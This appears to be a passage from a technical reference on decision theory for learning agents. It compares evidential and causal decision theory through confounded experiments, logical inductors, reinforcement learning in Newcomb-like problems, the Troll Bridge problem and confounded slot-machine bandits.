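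Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who defends EDT, thinks that causation is nothing more than statistical patterns of this kind, at least for making decisions. On his account, a causal graph summarises which variables are independent of each other. If an agent's beliefs satisfy all the independencies in a graph that includes the agent itself, and the agent conditions on everything that goes into its decision, EDT recommends the same acts as CDT does with that graph. Critics objected that different graphs can imply the same independencies. For example, a chain of three variables implies the same ones whether its arrows all run forwards or all run backwards. Christiano answered that such graphs imply different independencies once they include the agent's decision.

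The example supports his claim. Records of smoking and the lesion alone cannot show which causes the other. Adding the mixture, D, gives two possible graphs. In D → A → L, the lesion depends on the mixture, but not once the act is known. In D → A ← L, the lesion depends on the mixture only once the act is known. The table shows this difference in numbers. An agent with no concept of causation could therefore use records that include D to choose between the graphs.

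Sjölander takes arrows to mean more than independencies. He writes each arrow into an equation in which the causes on the right determine the effect on the left, and the equation can't be reversed even if the reversal would be consistent with the probabilities. If he is right, the independencies are evidence about causes and could be misleading.

The agent's experiments mislead it if the lesion also influences which mixture it uses. Suppose the agent picks the 90% mixture in 58% of the rounds with the lesion and in 42% of the rounds without it, and otherwise picks the 10% mixture. The lesion will then be present in 58% of the rounds at the higher mixture and 42% at the lower, just as if smoking caused it. The agent could use a second random device to pick the mixture, but it would then have to trust that device, so it would still be making an assumption, now about the choice of mixture rather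 than the choice of act.

The agent still has some protection. With the same 20% leak in the choice of act, the lesion would now be present in 72% of smoking rounds at the lower mixture and 64% at the higher, whereas a real effect would keep the share at 60%. To imitate a real effect completely, the lesion would also have to influence the act by different amounts at each mixture. The agent would have to smoke in 93% of the rounds with the lesion and 86% of the others at the 90% mixture, and in 14% and 7% at the 10% mixture. Programs that learn causal graphs often rely on the assumption, called faithfulness, that no such exact coincidences occur. This is reasonable for a lesion, but less reasonable for a predictor that knows how the agent tests its graph and wants to deceive it.

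The learnability argument holds for an agent that keeps to one mixture and considers only its acts and their results. But an agent that varies its mixture and assumes faithfulness can discover that its experiments are confounded, so the argument does not establish that every graph an agent can learn will satisfy implementability.

### When it happened, what the device drew, and which way the agent leaned

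Time order can also help. Suppose a doctor scans the agent each morning and shows it the result in the evening. If the scan found the lesion before the agent smoked, smoking did not cause it. An agent that accepts that causes come before their effects can learn a graph in which implementability fails. That rule is itself an assumption about causes, though the agent may have plenty of experience to support it. The agent cannot tell from the scan whether the lesion influenced the smoking or something earlier influenced both. Time order also does not help with facts that have no date, such as what a program will output when two copies of it run in different places. Demski's law of logical causality deliberately overrides time order so that a prediction made yesterday can count as an effect of what the agent does today.

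Before it acts, the agent can also record what its device selected. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) studies repeated choices in which patients may not take the treatment they are assigned. In one of its examples, rich patients are healthier and always take the treatment, while poor patients take it only when a doctor prescribes it. Comparing patients who took the treatment with those who didn't therefore makes the treatment look better than it is. But records of who followed the prescription give some information about who is rich, because only rich patients take the treatment without one.

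In the 1,000 rounds at a 50:50 mixture, the device and the act would disagree about 100 times. The lesion would be present whenever the agent smoked against the draw and absent whenever it abstained against the draw. If the agent sorted the rounds by the draw instead of the act, it would find the lesion in half of each group and conclude that smoking has no effect on the lesion. This check exposes a lesion that makes the agent disobey its device, but not one that affects the device itself, because the draw and the act then always match.

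A third source of information is the agent's own inclination before it randomises. In a problem that Elias Bareinboim and colleagues introduced in 2015, drunk and sober gamblers choose between slot machines whose payouts depend on whether the gambler is drunk. Suppose, with invented figures, that drunk gamblers lean towards one machine and sober gamblers towards another, and that each machine pays out 10% of the time to gamblers who lean towards it and 50% of the time to the rest. If half of the gamblers are drunk, both machines will pay out 30% of the time in a randomised trial. A gambler who notices which machine he leans towards and plays the other will win 50% of the time. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such problems as a distinct kind of learning, called counterfactual randomisation, in which the agent records both what it was inclined to do and what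 it did. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, using the inclination does not change which policy is best.

This method applies the tickle defence to learning. An agent that knows its inclination can look for an act's effect by comparing rounds in which it had the same inclination. But *Compliance-Aware Bandits* warns that information about inclinations may be unavailable in practice. Knowing the inclination also doesn't help if the lesion acts on the agent's hand after the inclination has formed.

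### Agents that learn to predict themselves

Demski first developed the learnability argument while studying agents built on logical inductors, which are programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and keep revising them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices must not allow any trader whose strategy a computer can run reasonably fast to make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The paper describes a program that satisfies this condition. The program learns, for instance, to give a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being 7, if there is no quick way to find the digit. It also learns to estimate its own current probabilities accurately. It is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run.

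A logical inductor can assign probabilities to statements about the outputs of programs, so an agent can use one to predict its own acts and their results. The two simplest designs are LIEDT and LICDT. LIEDT values an act by the inductor's expected utility given that the agent takes it, while LICDT uses the expected utility given that the agent takes it as an experiment. The restriction to experiments is meant to remove correlations between the act and its hidden causes, as a randomised trial does.

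Both designs need to explore. Traders can bet on what will happen if the agent takes a certain act, and the bets are cancelled if it doesn't. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that a trader can therefore back a false forecast for an act that the agent never takes, lose nothing, and do the same in the next round. If the forecast outcome is bad enough, the agent will keep avoiding the act.

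The agent explores whenever the statement "the inductor gives this statement a probability below ε" is true. That probability is the statement's market price. Traders would buy the statement if its price were clearly below ε, since it would then be true, and sell it if the price were clearly above ε, since it would then be false. The price therefore stays close to ε. Neither the inductor nor any other reasonably fast predictor can do much better than to give each round a probability of ε of being exploratory.

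Demski proved that LIEDT takes both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor uses the same inductor as the agent. Let p be the inductor's probability that the agent will take one box. The predictor puts 10 units in the opaque box with probability p, and the agent loses 1 unit if it takes only that box. One-boxing is therefore worth 10p − 1 and two-boxing 10p. Because the inductor has access to its own probabilities, the agent knows p before it acts, so its act gives no further information about what is in the box. In the long run, the agent takes one box only when exploring. If it explores this way in 1% of rounds, it earns about 0.1 units a round, while an agent that always took one box would earn 9.

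If the predictor knows exactly what the agent will do, even when the agent explores, one-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing is worth nothing. LIEDT then takes one box, and so does LICDT, although it was meant to follow CDT. In every experiment LICDT makes, the money is there if it takes one box and absent if it takes both, just as it would be if taking one box put the money there. LICDT cannot learn that the prediction came first, so in practice it treats the prediction as an effect of its act.

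The same thing happens, with worse results, in XOR Blackmail, the general form of the termite letter. In Demski's version, a disaster that costs 2 units occurs in 1% of rounds. Someone who can predict both the disaster and the agent's response sends a letter asking for 1 unit if either the disaster occurs or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the logical term for this condition.

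| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −3 | −1 |
| Refuse | −2 | 0 |

Paying costs 1 unit whether or not there is a disaster. But once a letter has arrived, paying always results in −1 and refusing in −2. LICDT explores both responses, finds these results, and learns to pay. If the arrows in its causal graph had been correct, it would have refused. An agent that always refuses receives a letter only when there is a disaster, and loses 0.02 units a round on average. An agent that always pays receives a letter in the 99% of rounds without a disaster and pays each time, so it loses an average of 1.01 units a round, including losses from disasters.

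Demski later noticed that these agents might refuse after all, if their exploration rule makes them do something else whenever they become too sure of what they will do. Suppose the disaster is much rarer than exploration. If the agent often paid, almost every letter would come because it was about to pay. The inductor would learn this and, on seeing a letter, become nearly certain that the agent would pay. That would trigger the exploration rule, and the agent would refuse. The agent therefore can't keep paying often, so the blackmailer seldom finds it worthwhile to write. Demski considers the reasoning absurd, since the agent refuses because it is almost sure that it will pay.

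The same rule makes the agent lose a prize in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that saw a full box often enough would learn that it always takes only that box. Once it became too sure of this, the rule would make it take both boxes, and the predictor would leave the large box empty permanently.

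### Reinforcement learning when others can predict the learner

Logical inductors are theoretical constructions, but similar results hold for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trying acts and receiving rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments where rewards depend on the learner's policy, meaning its probabilities for each act, as well as on the act it takes. In the paper's self-driving car example, other drivers may cut in front of a car more often if its type is known for driving cautiously, however it drives that day.

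The learners keep an estimated value for each act in each situation, revise it after every reward, and increasingly favour acts with high values. The main theorem is that if such a learner keeps exploring, develops accurate estimates and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. If some other act were better given that policy, the learner would eventually discover this by exploring and change its policy.

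In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability p with which the learner's policy takes one box. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5, so two-boxing earns 5 more at any fixed p. But the best policy is to always take one box, which raises p to 1 and earns 10. A learner that keeps exploring can settle only on two-boxing, which earns 5. A learner that stops exploring early could settle on one-boxing, because it no longer collects evidence that two-boxing earns more.

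The result changes if the predictor foresees the act itself with, for example, 90% accuracy. With the same prizes, one-boxing then earns 9 on average and two-boxing 6. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem because the rewards depend only on the act, so a standard learner will find that one-boxing earns more. It will behave exactly as if its act caused the prediction. They think predicting the policy is more realistic for AI, because a program can make its draws hard to predict even for someone who has read its code and knows the probabilities.

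Learners of this kind may never settle on a policy. In a symmetrical version of Death in Damascus, where Death reads the man's policy, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value cannot do this, so it never converges, but a learner whose probabilities rise smoothly with its estimates can. In simulations of a version where dying in Aleppo still earns 5, such learners usually found the right mixture, going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, provided they reduced their exploration slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which even these learners almost surely never converge. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where a loss subtracts ten times what a win adds, five simulated learners kept cycling between the moves, and each cycle lasted longer than the one before.

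Earlier work by Albert and Heiner and by Oesterheld, which Bell and colleagues cite, lets the learner assign values to whole policies instead of single acts. Such a learner usually converges to the policy with the highest expected utility under EDT, which in Newcomb's problem means taking one box. An agent can learn that the prediction changes with its policy by trying different policies. If it only varies its acts under a fixed policy, it learns what each act earns while the prediction stays the same. Experimenting with policies is sound only if nothing else that matters to the agent influences which policy it tries. The agent faced the same difficulty when it varied its mixture to test for a leak.

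Some environments depend on even more than the policy the agent is following. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that simulates the learner to determine what it would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The learner gains 1 if it does the same as the simulation and loses 1 otherwise, so it is rewarded for ignoring rewards. To explain its rewards, the learner would need a model of how it learns, which a list of past acts and rewards does not directly supply.

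In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that judges each policy by its worst expected result among the hypotheses it cannot assign probabilities to. With $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the other, it takes one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55% and both boxes when it is below, which is the policy that earns the most. But the designers gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that an agent can plan well if it already knows how the prediction depends on its policy. How an agent could learn this for itself remains an open question.

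### The price of exploring

Learning by experiment also requires the agent to try acts that may be disastrous. Demski illustrates this with the Scary Door problem. An agent thinks there is some chance that doors of a particular shade of red conceal monsters that will destroy the universe if disturbed. It can learn little about whether they do without opening one. If there are no monsters, opening the doors would sometimes be useful. An agent that explores will open one sooner or later. If it opens 1% of the doors it meets, its chance of passing 500 without opening any is below 1%. An agent that refuses to explore is safe, but it may never learn how to do well in its world.

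Jessica Taylor's construction, COEDT, does not remove this trade-off. It spares an agent from experimenting with the $5 and $10 notes only because the agent already knows what each is worth. An agent facing a scary door lacks that knowledge and has to rely on its initial beliefs, so those beliefs need to be good.

Aryal and colleagues measured the trade-off on a small problem. Their learners chose between two options that gave a reward of 1 unit with probability 0.7 or 0.3, without knowing which was which. In risky worlds, the option with the higher chance of reward sometimes caused a loss of 1,000 units. When 99% of worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian learner started out 99% sure that its world was safe, its median loss was about 610 units compared with the best policy for someone who knew the facts. The worst-case agent lost about 10. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian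 learner knew it, the Bayesian lost 0.4 units and the worst-case agent about 40, because it kept avoiding an option that was nearly always harmless.

Caution also makes an agent's experiments harder to trust. An agent that fears an act will try it rarely, and the rarer the act, the smaller the leak has to be for the results to be reliable. By the 4% limit from the smoking example, an agent that chose a red door once in every 100,000 doors would need a randomising device that failed less than once in 2.5 million doors.

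## Do random trials show what happens when an act is chosen deliberately?

If a randomising device never leaks, the agent's experiments correctly show what happens when it does something because the device selected it. But the agent usually wants to know what will happen if it decides to do the same thing regularly. The results can differ when other people or programs respond to how the agent decides.

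In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine an applicant for a security guard job who occasionally tries an act at random as an experiment. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, but he may fail to foresee a single random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so stealing can pay when tried at random. But if the applicant concluded that stealing pays and became someone who steals, the interviewer would notice and hire someone else.

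### Defection that nobody imitates

Scott Garrabrant describes a similar failure in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. An agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. With the payoffs used earlier for two copies of a program, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p, its estimate of how likely the agent is to cooperate. The opponent cannot predict when the agent will experiment.

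If the agent cooperates in 99% of rounds and defects in the other 1% as an experiment, p is 0.99 in every round. Cooperating earns 2.97 on average and defecting earns 3.97, so the agent starts to defect more often. The opponent notices and lowers p, but defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating at any value of p. Eventually the agent cooperates only as an experiment, in 1% of rounds. Defecting now earns 1.03 and cooperating earns 0.03. The agent's average payoff has fallen from 2.98 to 1.02.

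Each of the agent's comparisons was accurate. But like the learners that settled on two-boxing, the agent compared acts while the prediction stayed the same, so it could not learn from those comparisons that the prediction depends on the policy.

If the opponent could foresee the experiments, the agent would learn to cooperate. But the agent can't simply make its experiments easier to foresee. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that knew when it was not about to experiment could treat those rounds as a separate case and ignore what it had learned from experimenting. The agent must therefore be unable to foresee its own experiments, and an opponent with the same information usually can't foresee them either.

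Sometimes an act benefits an agent only in situations other than the one where the agent performs it. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating his true belief. If Alice always shows low cards, she loses nothing on them, but Bob can infer that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on every high card, an average of 50 cents a round. If she hides every card, Bob states a probability of one half, and she loses 25 cents a round.

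Suppose Alice plays many rounds and experiments with her low cards. If she usually shows them, hiding one costs her about $1, because Bob takes it for a high card. If she usually hides them, showing one saves her 25 cents. Her experiments favour showing low cards in both cases. Hiding them is the better policy, but it helps her only in the rounds when she draws a high card.

Garrabrant's second obstacle has the same structure, with a predictor that foresees even exploratory acts. An agent sees a random bit and then takes $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large bonus if the predictor thinks it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The agent learns to take the $10 every time and misses the bonus, because taking the $5 when the bit is 0 earns it nothing extra, and when the bit is 1 it can no longer affect what it would have done had the bit been 0.

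### Fair decision problems

Demski proposed a fairness condition while comparing LIEDT, which evaluates an act using every occasion on which the agent does it, with LICDT, which uses only the experimental ones. The condition requires that two agents who end up with the same probabilities for their acts also end up with the same expected utility for each act. It also requires that an act have the same expected utility whether or not the agent did it as an experiment. Demski argues that without such a condition, an environment could reward agents for their reasons and single out one decision theory for punishment. He considers the definition provisional.

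The game against the imitator satisfies both parts of the fairness condition. Payoffs depend only on the agent's act and on p, so at any given p an experimental defection earns the same as a deliberate one. So fairness in this sense doesn't make an experiment a reliable guide to the effects of adopting a new policy. LIEDT and LICDT both learn to defect, but that policy earns only 1.02 a round.

The condition does exclude the earlier game of matching pennies, in which a powerful opponent foresees the move the agent prefers but not its experiments. With the same payoffs (1 if the pennies differ, 0.1 for two heads and 0 for two tails), LIEDT earns about 0.1 a round. The figures for LICDT are this reference's own calculation. Let h be the share of rounds in which LICDT prefers heads. The opponent plays heads in those rounds and tails in the rest, so an experimental tails earns h on average and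 an experimental heads earns 1 − 0.9h. The two are equal when h is about 0.53. LICDT therefore ends up deliberately playing tails in almost half of all rounds, earning nothing in them, and averages about 0.05 a round overall.

If the agent does an act only as an experiment, LIEDT and LICDT use the same occasions and give the act the same value, even without the fairness condition. If the agent also does the act deliberately, the second part of the condition states that the two values are equal. The condition therefore comes very close to assuming that the two designs agree about the value of an act. Demski calls the agreement "sort of obvious" from the definitions.

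It is harder to tell whether the two designs end up behaving alike. If a problem is fair and the payoffs change continuously with the agent's probabilities, at least one set of probabilities is stable for both designs. But the designs might settle on different stable probabilities, or never settle. Demski's proof that they end up behaving alike covers only problems in which utility depends only on the act and no two acts are equally good. He conjectured a broader result.

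The condition also excludes many ordinary situations, because employers, friends and courts treat people differently depending on why they did something. Demski concedes that agents should be able to handle some problems of this kind. Fairness is more useful as a test of whether an agent's experiments apply to its deliberate acts than as an assumption about the problems it will face.

### Troll Bridge

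Sam Eisenstat's *Troll Bridge* problem violates fairness in an extreme way. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth 10, staying on the near side 0, and being on the bridge when it explodes −10. In the exploration version, the dumb reasons are experimenting and having faulty logic.

A simple reinforcement learner, which only keeps average results, may never learn to cross. If it starts with a low estimate of the value of crossing, it crosses only as an experiment, and every crossing ends in an explosion. If it starts with a high estimate, it crosses deliberately and does well. With 99 deliberate crossings for every experimental one, crossing earns 9.8 on average. LIEDT could use that average and keep crossing, at least at first. LICDT would count only the experimental crossings, value crossing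 at −10, and not choose to cross.

In this problem, the draw that makes the agent experiment also makes the troll blow up the bridge. The randomising device is therefore the confounder, because its draw influences both the act and the payoff. Implementability fails, since one may leave the draw out of the causal graph only if it has no connection with anything except through the act. A more reliable device would not help, because nothing is tampering with this one.

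The problem is worse for an agent that reasons about itself. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic. On rare occasions it explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross or stay. If it gives an act probability zero, a safety rule makes it do that act at once. Otherwise it chooses the act with the higher expected utility.

The argument uses Löb's theorem, which concerns statements about proofs. If the axioms can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", they can also prove S. Let S be the statement "if I cross in this round, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows:

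1. Suppose S has a proof and I cross.
2. I believe whatever I can prove, so I expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. I can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. I must have crossed as an experiment, or because faulty logic triggered my safety rule. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so I get −10.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.

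The agent now crosses only when it explores, and each of those crossings ends in an explosion, as it predicted. It would have been safe if it had crossed deliberately. *Troll Bridge* adds that a closely related agent would refuse to cross even if the penalty were as small as 0.000001. That agent is certain of the explosion, so it never weighs a small risk against a gain of 10. The post also says, omitting the proof for this case, that an agent built on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then discover the argument and stop.

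The post compares this to the smoking lesion. Faulty logic would make the agent cross and also make the troll blow up the bridge, much as the lesion promotes smoking and causes cancer. The agent stays put because crossing would be a sign that something was wrong with it. In a simpler example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent always takes the left path because it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would do many other harmful things. The agent is uncertain enough about its act to calculate a value for going right, but that value is a poor guide to what would happen if it chose to go right.

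*Musings on Exploration*, another forum post, calls the troll problem unfair because the troll targets the ability to run randomised trials, which agents need to learn what causes what. One can design a troll against almost any method of exploring. Some learners overestimate acts they haven't tried, or add a bonus for the information an act would bring. A troll can blow up the bridge whenever that overestimate or bonus makes the learner cross. The author made an exception for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and does what would be best if that hypothesis were true. A commenter pointed out that this method also randomises, and the author accepted that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing was not the agent's top-ranked act.

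The charge of unfairness is convincing for the simple learner, which has never seen a deliberate crossing and has no reason to expect one to go better. It is less convincing for an agent that has already crossed deliberately thousands of times, since that agent has the right data and disregards it because of a circular argument. Defenders of the argument reply that it isn't obviously unreasonable, because an agent that needs a proof before it crosses would have to prove its own logic consistent, and only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. This explains why such an agent might not cross, but it doesn't justify being certain that the bridge would explode.

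### Doing whatever one is sure one will not do

The safety rule that makes the troll's trap possible exists to prevent a different mistake. Consider an agent that can take $5 or $10 and looks for proofs about what each choice earns. If it proved that taking the $5 earns $5 and taking the $10 earns nothing, it would take the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, I earn nothing" would then be true, because in logic any conditional with a false first half is true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the $5.

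The remedy is the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other. If the agent proves that it won't do something, it immediately does it. As long as its logic is consistent, the agent can then never prove what it will do, so the argument for taking the $5 fails and the rule is never triggered. The counterpart for agents that use probabilities is the exploration rule described earlier, which makes them do any act they give a probability below some threshold, so exploration depends on their own forecasts instead of a coin toss.

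The agent's forecasts depend on what it observes, however, and other parties can influence that. In XOR Blackmail, where a letter arrives if either a disaster occurs or the agent will pay, but not both, the letter can make the agent so sure it will pay that the rule makes it refuse. How much this protects the agent depends on the figures. Let δ be the share of rounds with a disaster and r the share in which the agent would pay on receiving a letter. If the two are independent,

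P(pay | letter) = r(1 − δ) / [r(1 − δ) + (1 − r)δ]

With a threshold of 1%, the rule prevents this probability from staying above 99%. If disasters occur in one round in 10,000, r can be at most about 1%. With the costs used earlier, 1 unit for paying and 2 for a disaster, the agent then loses up to 0.01 units a round, compared with about 1 for an agent that always pays and 0.0002 for one that always refuses. If disasters occur in 1% of rounds, r can be as high as one half, and the agent can lose about 0.5 units a round. The protection therefore depends on how rare the disaster is compared with the threshold, which is unrelated to whether paying is sensible.

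Under the chicken rule, unlike with an ordinary coin toss, the letter's arrival triggers the experiment, so the blackmailer has some control over when the agent experiments. *Troll Bridge* concludes that agents of this kind need such a rule to avoid false proofs about acts they don't take, but that the rule makes them vulnerable to another false proof.

### When the agent's inclination is useful evidence

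So far the agent's experiments have misled it because others respond to its policy or its reasons. They can also mislead it when nobody is predicting anything. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, give the original version of the slot-machine problem described earlier. The gambler's inclination there depends on whether he is drunk and also on whether the machines' lights are blinking, but he doesn't know this about himself. The casino does know, and sets the chances of winning accordingly:

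| Gambler and lights | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Gambler leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | 10% | 50% | Machine 1 |
| Sober, blinking | 50% | 10% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, not blinking | 40% | 20% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, blinking | 20% | 40% | Machine 1 |

All four combinations are equally common. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, and state inspectors test this by assigning gamblers from the floor to machines at random. Under random assignment, both machines pay out 30% of the time and pass the inspection.

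The inspectors' trial was properly randomised, and it correctly measured what each machine pays to someone who arrives at it by chance, but hardly anyone in the casino arrives that way. Standard learning programs don't help the gamblers either, because they look for the machine with the best results under random assignment, and the two machines are equally good by that measure. But a gambler who notices which machine he is about to play and switches to the other wins 45% of the time.

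One can work out the 45% without knowing anything about drink or lights. Half of the gamblers lean towards machine 1, and they win on it 15% of the time. In the trial, machine 1 paid out 30% of the time across all gamblers. So if w is the chance of winning on machine 1 for those who lean towards machine 2, then 0.3 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5w, which gives w = 0.45. This calculation needs both the casino's ordinary records and the trial's records. With three or more machines, the equation has too many unknowns, so the gamblers need a different kind of experiment.

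In a second casino, the gamblers have the same inclinations but the chances of winning differ. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2. Under random assignment, machine 2 looks slightly better, at 37.5% against 35%. The best strategy is again to switch, which neither comparison shows. The percentages for following inclination in the second casino, and for using it in both, come from averaging the casinos' payout tables.

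| Strategy | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Follow inclination | 15% | 27.5% |
| Play a machine that does best in a randomised trial | 30% | 37.5% |
| Use inclination as evidence | 45% | 45% |

Bareinboim and colleagues ran simulations of 1,000 plays each and measured how many fewer wins each program got than a player who could see the drink and the lights. In the first casino, a standard version of Thompson sampling fell short by about 150 wins, while a version that also took account of the gambler's inclination fell short by about 11. A third version, which also started with the casino's ordinary records, fell short by about 1. In the second casino, the three versions fell short by about 84, 13 and 5 wins, respectively.

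Bareinboim's (2020) lecture slides, *Towards Causal Reinforcement Learning (CRL)*, label letting the gambler follow his inclination "EDT", assigning a machine at random "CDT", and randomising while taking account of the inclination "RDT", where the R stands for regret. The first two labels fit only agents that ignore their own inclinations. If drink and lights influence the act only through the inclination, then, as in the tickle defence, an agent that notices its inclination calculates the same values under EDT and CDT, 15% for following it and 45% for going against it. The casino example therefore shows that an agent using either theory can lose by ignoring what it knows about itself, but it doesn't favour a third theory over these two.

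Bareinboim notes that if an act has the same result for people of every inclination, their intuition provides no useful information, and a machine could in principle make the decision without them.

### Randomising without erasing the inclination

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* says that in an ordinary randomised trial, the experimenter bypasses the subject's deliberation entirely. In the counterfactual randomisation mentioned earlier, the experimenter instead interrupts people just before they act, records what they were about to do, and then assigns an act at random. The random assignment still removes confounding among people with the same inclination.

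Raghavan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, ask which such experiments are physically possible. Each subject, such as a patient or a round at a slot machine, can go through any causal process only once. An experimenter can therefore observe a gambler's inclination together with the result of the machine he was assigned, but not what he would have won on both machines in the same round. Even with the best possible equipment, an experimenter can directly sample a combination of facts only if none of the variables involved, including those needed to produce the facts, has to occur under two different conditions at once. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) builds on this result and stresses that a hypothetical quantity can be well defined even if no available experiment could measure it.

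Sometimes an experimenter can change a variable for only one of its effects. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine auditors who want to know whether an automated system issues more speeding tickets to cars of certain colours. The auditors edit the colour of the car in the video, because giving drivers cars of random colours might change how they drive. The system then receives footage of a red car, while the driver, in a blue one, drives as usual.

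For a broad class of repeated decisions, Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that the best strategy using such experiments is at least as good as the best one using ordinary randomisation. They illustrate the gain in two simulations. In one, a judge sends drug offenders to counselling or peer support. When the judge decides alone, 35% of offenders go three months without reoffending, with rates of 75% for high-risk offenders and 25% for low-risk ones. In a randomised trial, each treatment succeeds 60% of the time. Following the judge's decisions for high-risk offenders and the trial's results for the others raises the overall rate to 63%. The best strategy, which follows the judge's inclination for high-risk offenders and reverses it for low-risk ones, succeeds 75% of the time.

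In the other simulation, Alice wants to limit her time on a social network that tracks her habits. She keeps to her limit on 65% of days if she uses whichever device she feels inclined to use, her phone or her computer, on 70% if she chooses at random, and on 75% if she uses her inclination as evidence when choosing. She can reach 80% by logging in on a randomly chosen device to see what advertisements she gets, then choosing which device to use that day. These figures come from models invented to illustrate the theory, so they are weak evidence of how much real judges or users could gain.

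An agent that uses this method on itself has to decide what counts as its inclination. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* allows deliberation to go through several stages and defines the inclination as the choice the agent would have carried out without the interruption. That choice is clear enough when a gambler's hand is already on the lever, but a gambler who has learned to switch may soon reach for the other machine without thinking. If he treats that as his new inclination and switches again, he goes back to winning 15% of the time. He needs to record the earlier impulse, which still depends only on drink and lights.

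Recording the inclination works in the casino because the payouts depend on drink and lights, whatever the gambler finally does. It doesn't help an agent against Garrabrant's imitator. If the agent usually cooperates, it will find in its records that when it was inclined to cooperate, cooperating earned 2.97 and defecting 3.97. It might conclude that it should form an inclination to cooperate and then defect. But the imitator predicts the agent's final act, so once the agent makes a habit of this, the imitator will defect too.

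## Can the agreement be defended without the assumption?

Implementability makes EDT and CDT agree by ruling out hidden influences on the act. Abram Demski has argued that the theories should agree even when such influences exist. CDT values an act by its causal expectation, E[U | do(a)], and EDT values it by its conditional expectation, E[U | a]. On this view, an agent for which the two expectations differ has made a mistake, regardless of how good its randomising device is.

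### Correcting an expectation from experience

In 2018, Demski, posting as abramdemski, proposed that an agent should not be able to correct its causal expectations systematically. Supposing something that is already true should change nothing, so the causal expectation for an act the agent actually takes should match what follows. One mismatch may be bad luck, but if the results keep differing from the agent's expectations in similar situations, in a way it could easily have allowed for, the expectations are at fault.

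His example is the unfair game of matching pennies described earlier, in which the opponent sees the agent's move first. The agent gets 1 if the pennies differ and 0 if they match, so it always gets 0. Suppose it nevertheless thinks of the opponent's penny as fixed before it chooses. After every round, it concludes that the other move would have earned 1. It knows that whichever move it plays will lose, but it doesn't know in advance which it will play. Under CDT, it picks whichever move it least expects itself to pick. Its play then looks random, and its causal expectation for each move settles at 1/2.

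Now let the agent decline to play and take a sure 1/4. CDT rejects this because 1/2 is more. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent expects to win 500, wins nothing, and gives up 250. EDT values each move at 0 and takes the 1/4. (Demski's post names EDT as the theory that chases the 1/2, but the argument only makes sense if he meant CDT.)

One could blame the agent's causal graph instead of CDT. If the graph showed the opponent's move as an effect of the agent's move, CDT would also value each move at 0 and decline to play. According to Demski, Sam Eisenstat calls such games unfair because no move could do well in them. Demski would rather say the agent has false beliefs about what the other move would have earned.

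His principle is harder to accept when the graph is correct. In the smoking example with a 1% leak and an even mixture, the causal expectation is −490 for smoking and −500 for abstaining. The rounds in which the agent smokes average −495, because the lesion is present in 50.5% of them, and the rounds in which it abstains also average −495. An agent that corrected its expectations to match these averages would be indifferent, although smoking gains it 10 whether or not it has the lesion. A defender of CDT can reply that −490 is the expected result of smoking if a working coin had selected it, not a forecast of how smoking rounds turn out. A commenter on Demski's later work made a similar point, that CDT is a rule for choosing acts and not for forming beliefs. The principle therefore has little force against someone who doesn't treat causal expectations as forecasts.

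### Buying a bet and selling it back

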